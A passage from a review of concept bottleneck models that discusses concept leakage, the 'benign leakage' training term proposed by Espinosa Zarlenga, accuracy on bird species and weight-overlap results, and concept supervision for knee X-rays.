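Ordinary networks may have the same faults, but their activations have no labels to compare them with. Named concepts let researchers measure leakage and poor grounding, and then try to reduce both. Putting more weight on concept accuracy during training steadily reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on birds. Rounding the concept scores almost eliminates leakage, but the models then need a complete list of concepts. Restricting a network to small patches shows which part of the image produced a score,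 but it removed much of the species information from the bird models' scores.

Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed leakage for four kinds of model. One scored far lower than the others, at 0.002 compared with 0.05 or more, because it predicts the answer from the image and hardly uses its concept scores.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper instead proposes "benign leakage", where the extra information stays available but separate from the part of the model that a person corrects. To encourage this, training adds a third term to the loss, the error in the answer when all the named concepts are set to their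 true values. This term makes the model learn to use corrections properly.

The main test gave a model 22 of the bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers that it could use freely. It got 73.3% of the species right, while an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts and no unnamed numbers got 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved the first model's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 2.0 without the extra training term.

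This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that the leaky model reaches its predictions in the same way as the model without leakage, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The test also doesn't show that the score for a beak depends on the beak. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't explain any more with the same 22 concepts. But the explanation of the model without leakage covers everything f used, while most of the leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that none of the names describes.

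Adding concepts would close some of this gap but require more labels. The bird labels would also have to record what each photograph shows instead of what is typical of the species, and more than one person would have to check them. Koh and colleagues point out that good concepts can reduce the number of training images needed. Their sequential model of knee X-rays performed as well as an ordinary network while using about a quarter of the training images. This reduction is most likely in fields like radiology, where experts already grade images by an agreed list of signs.
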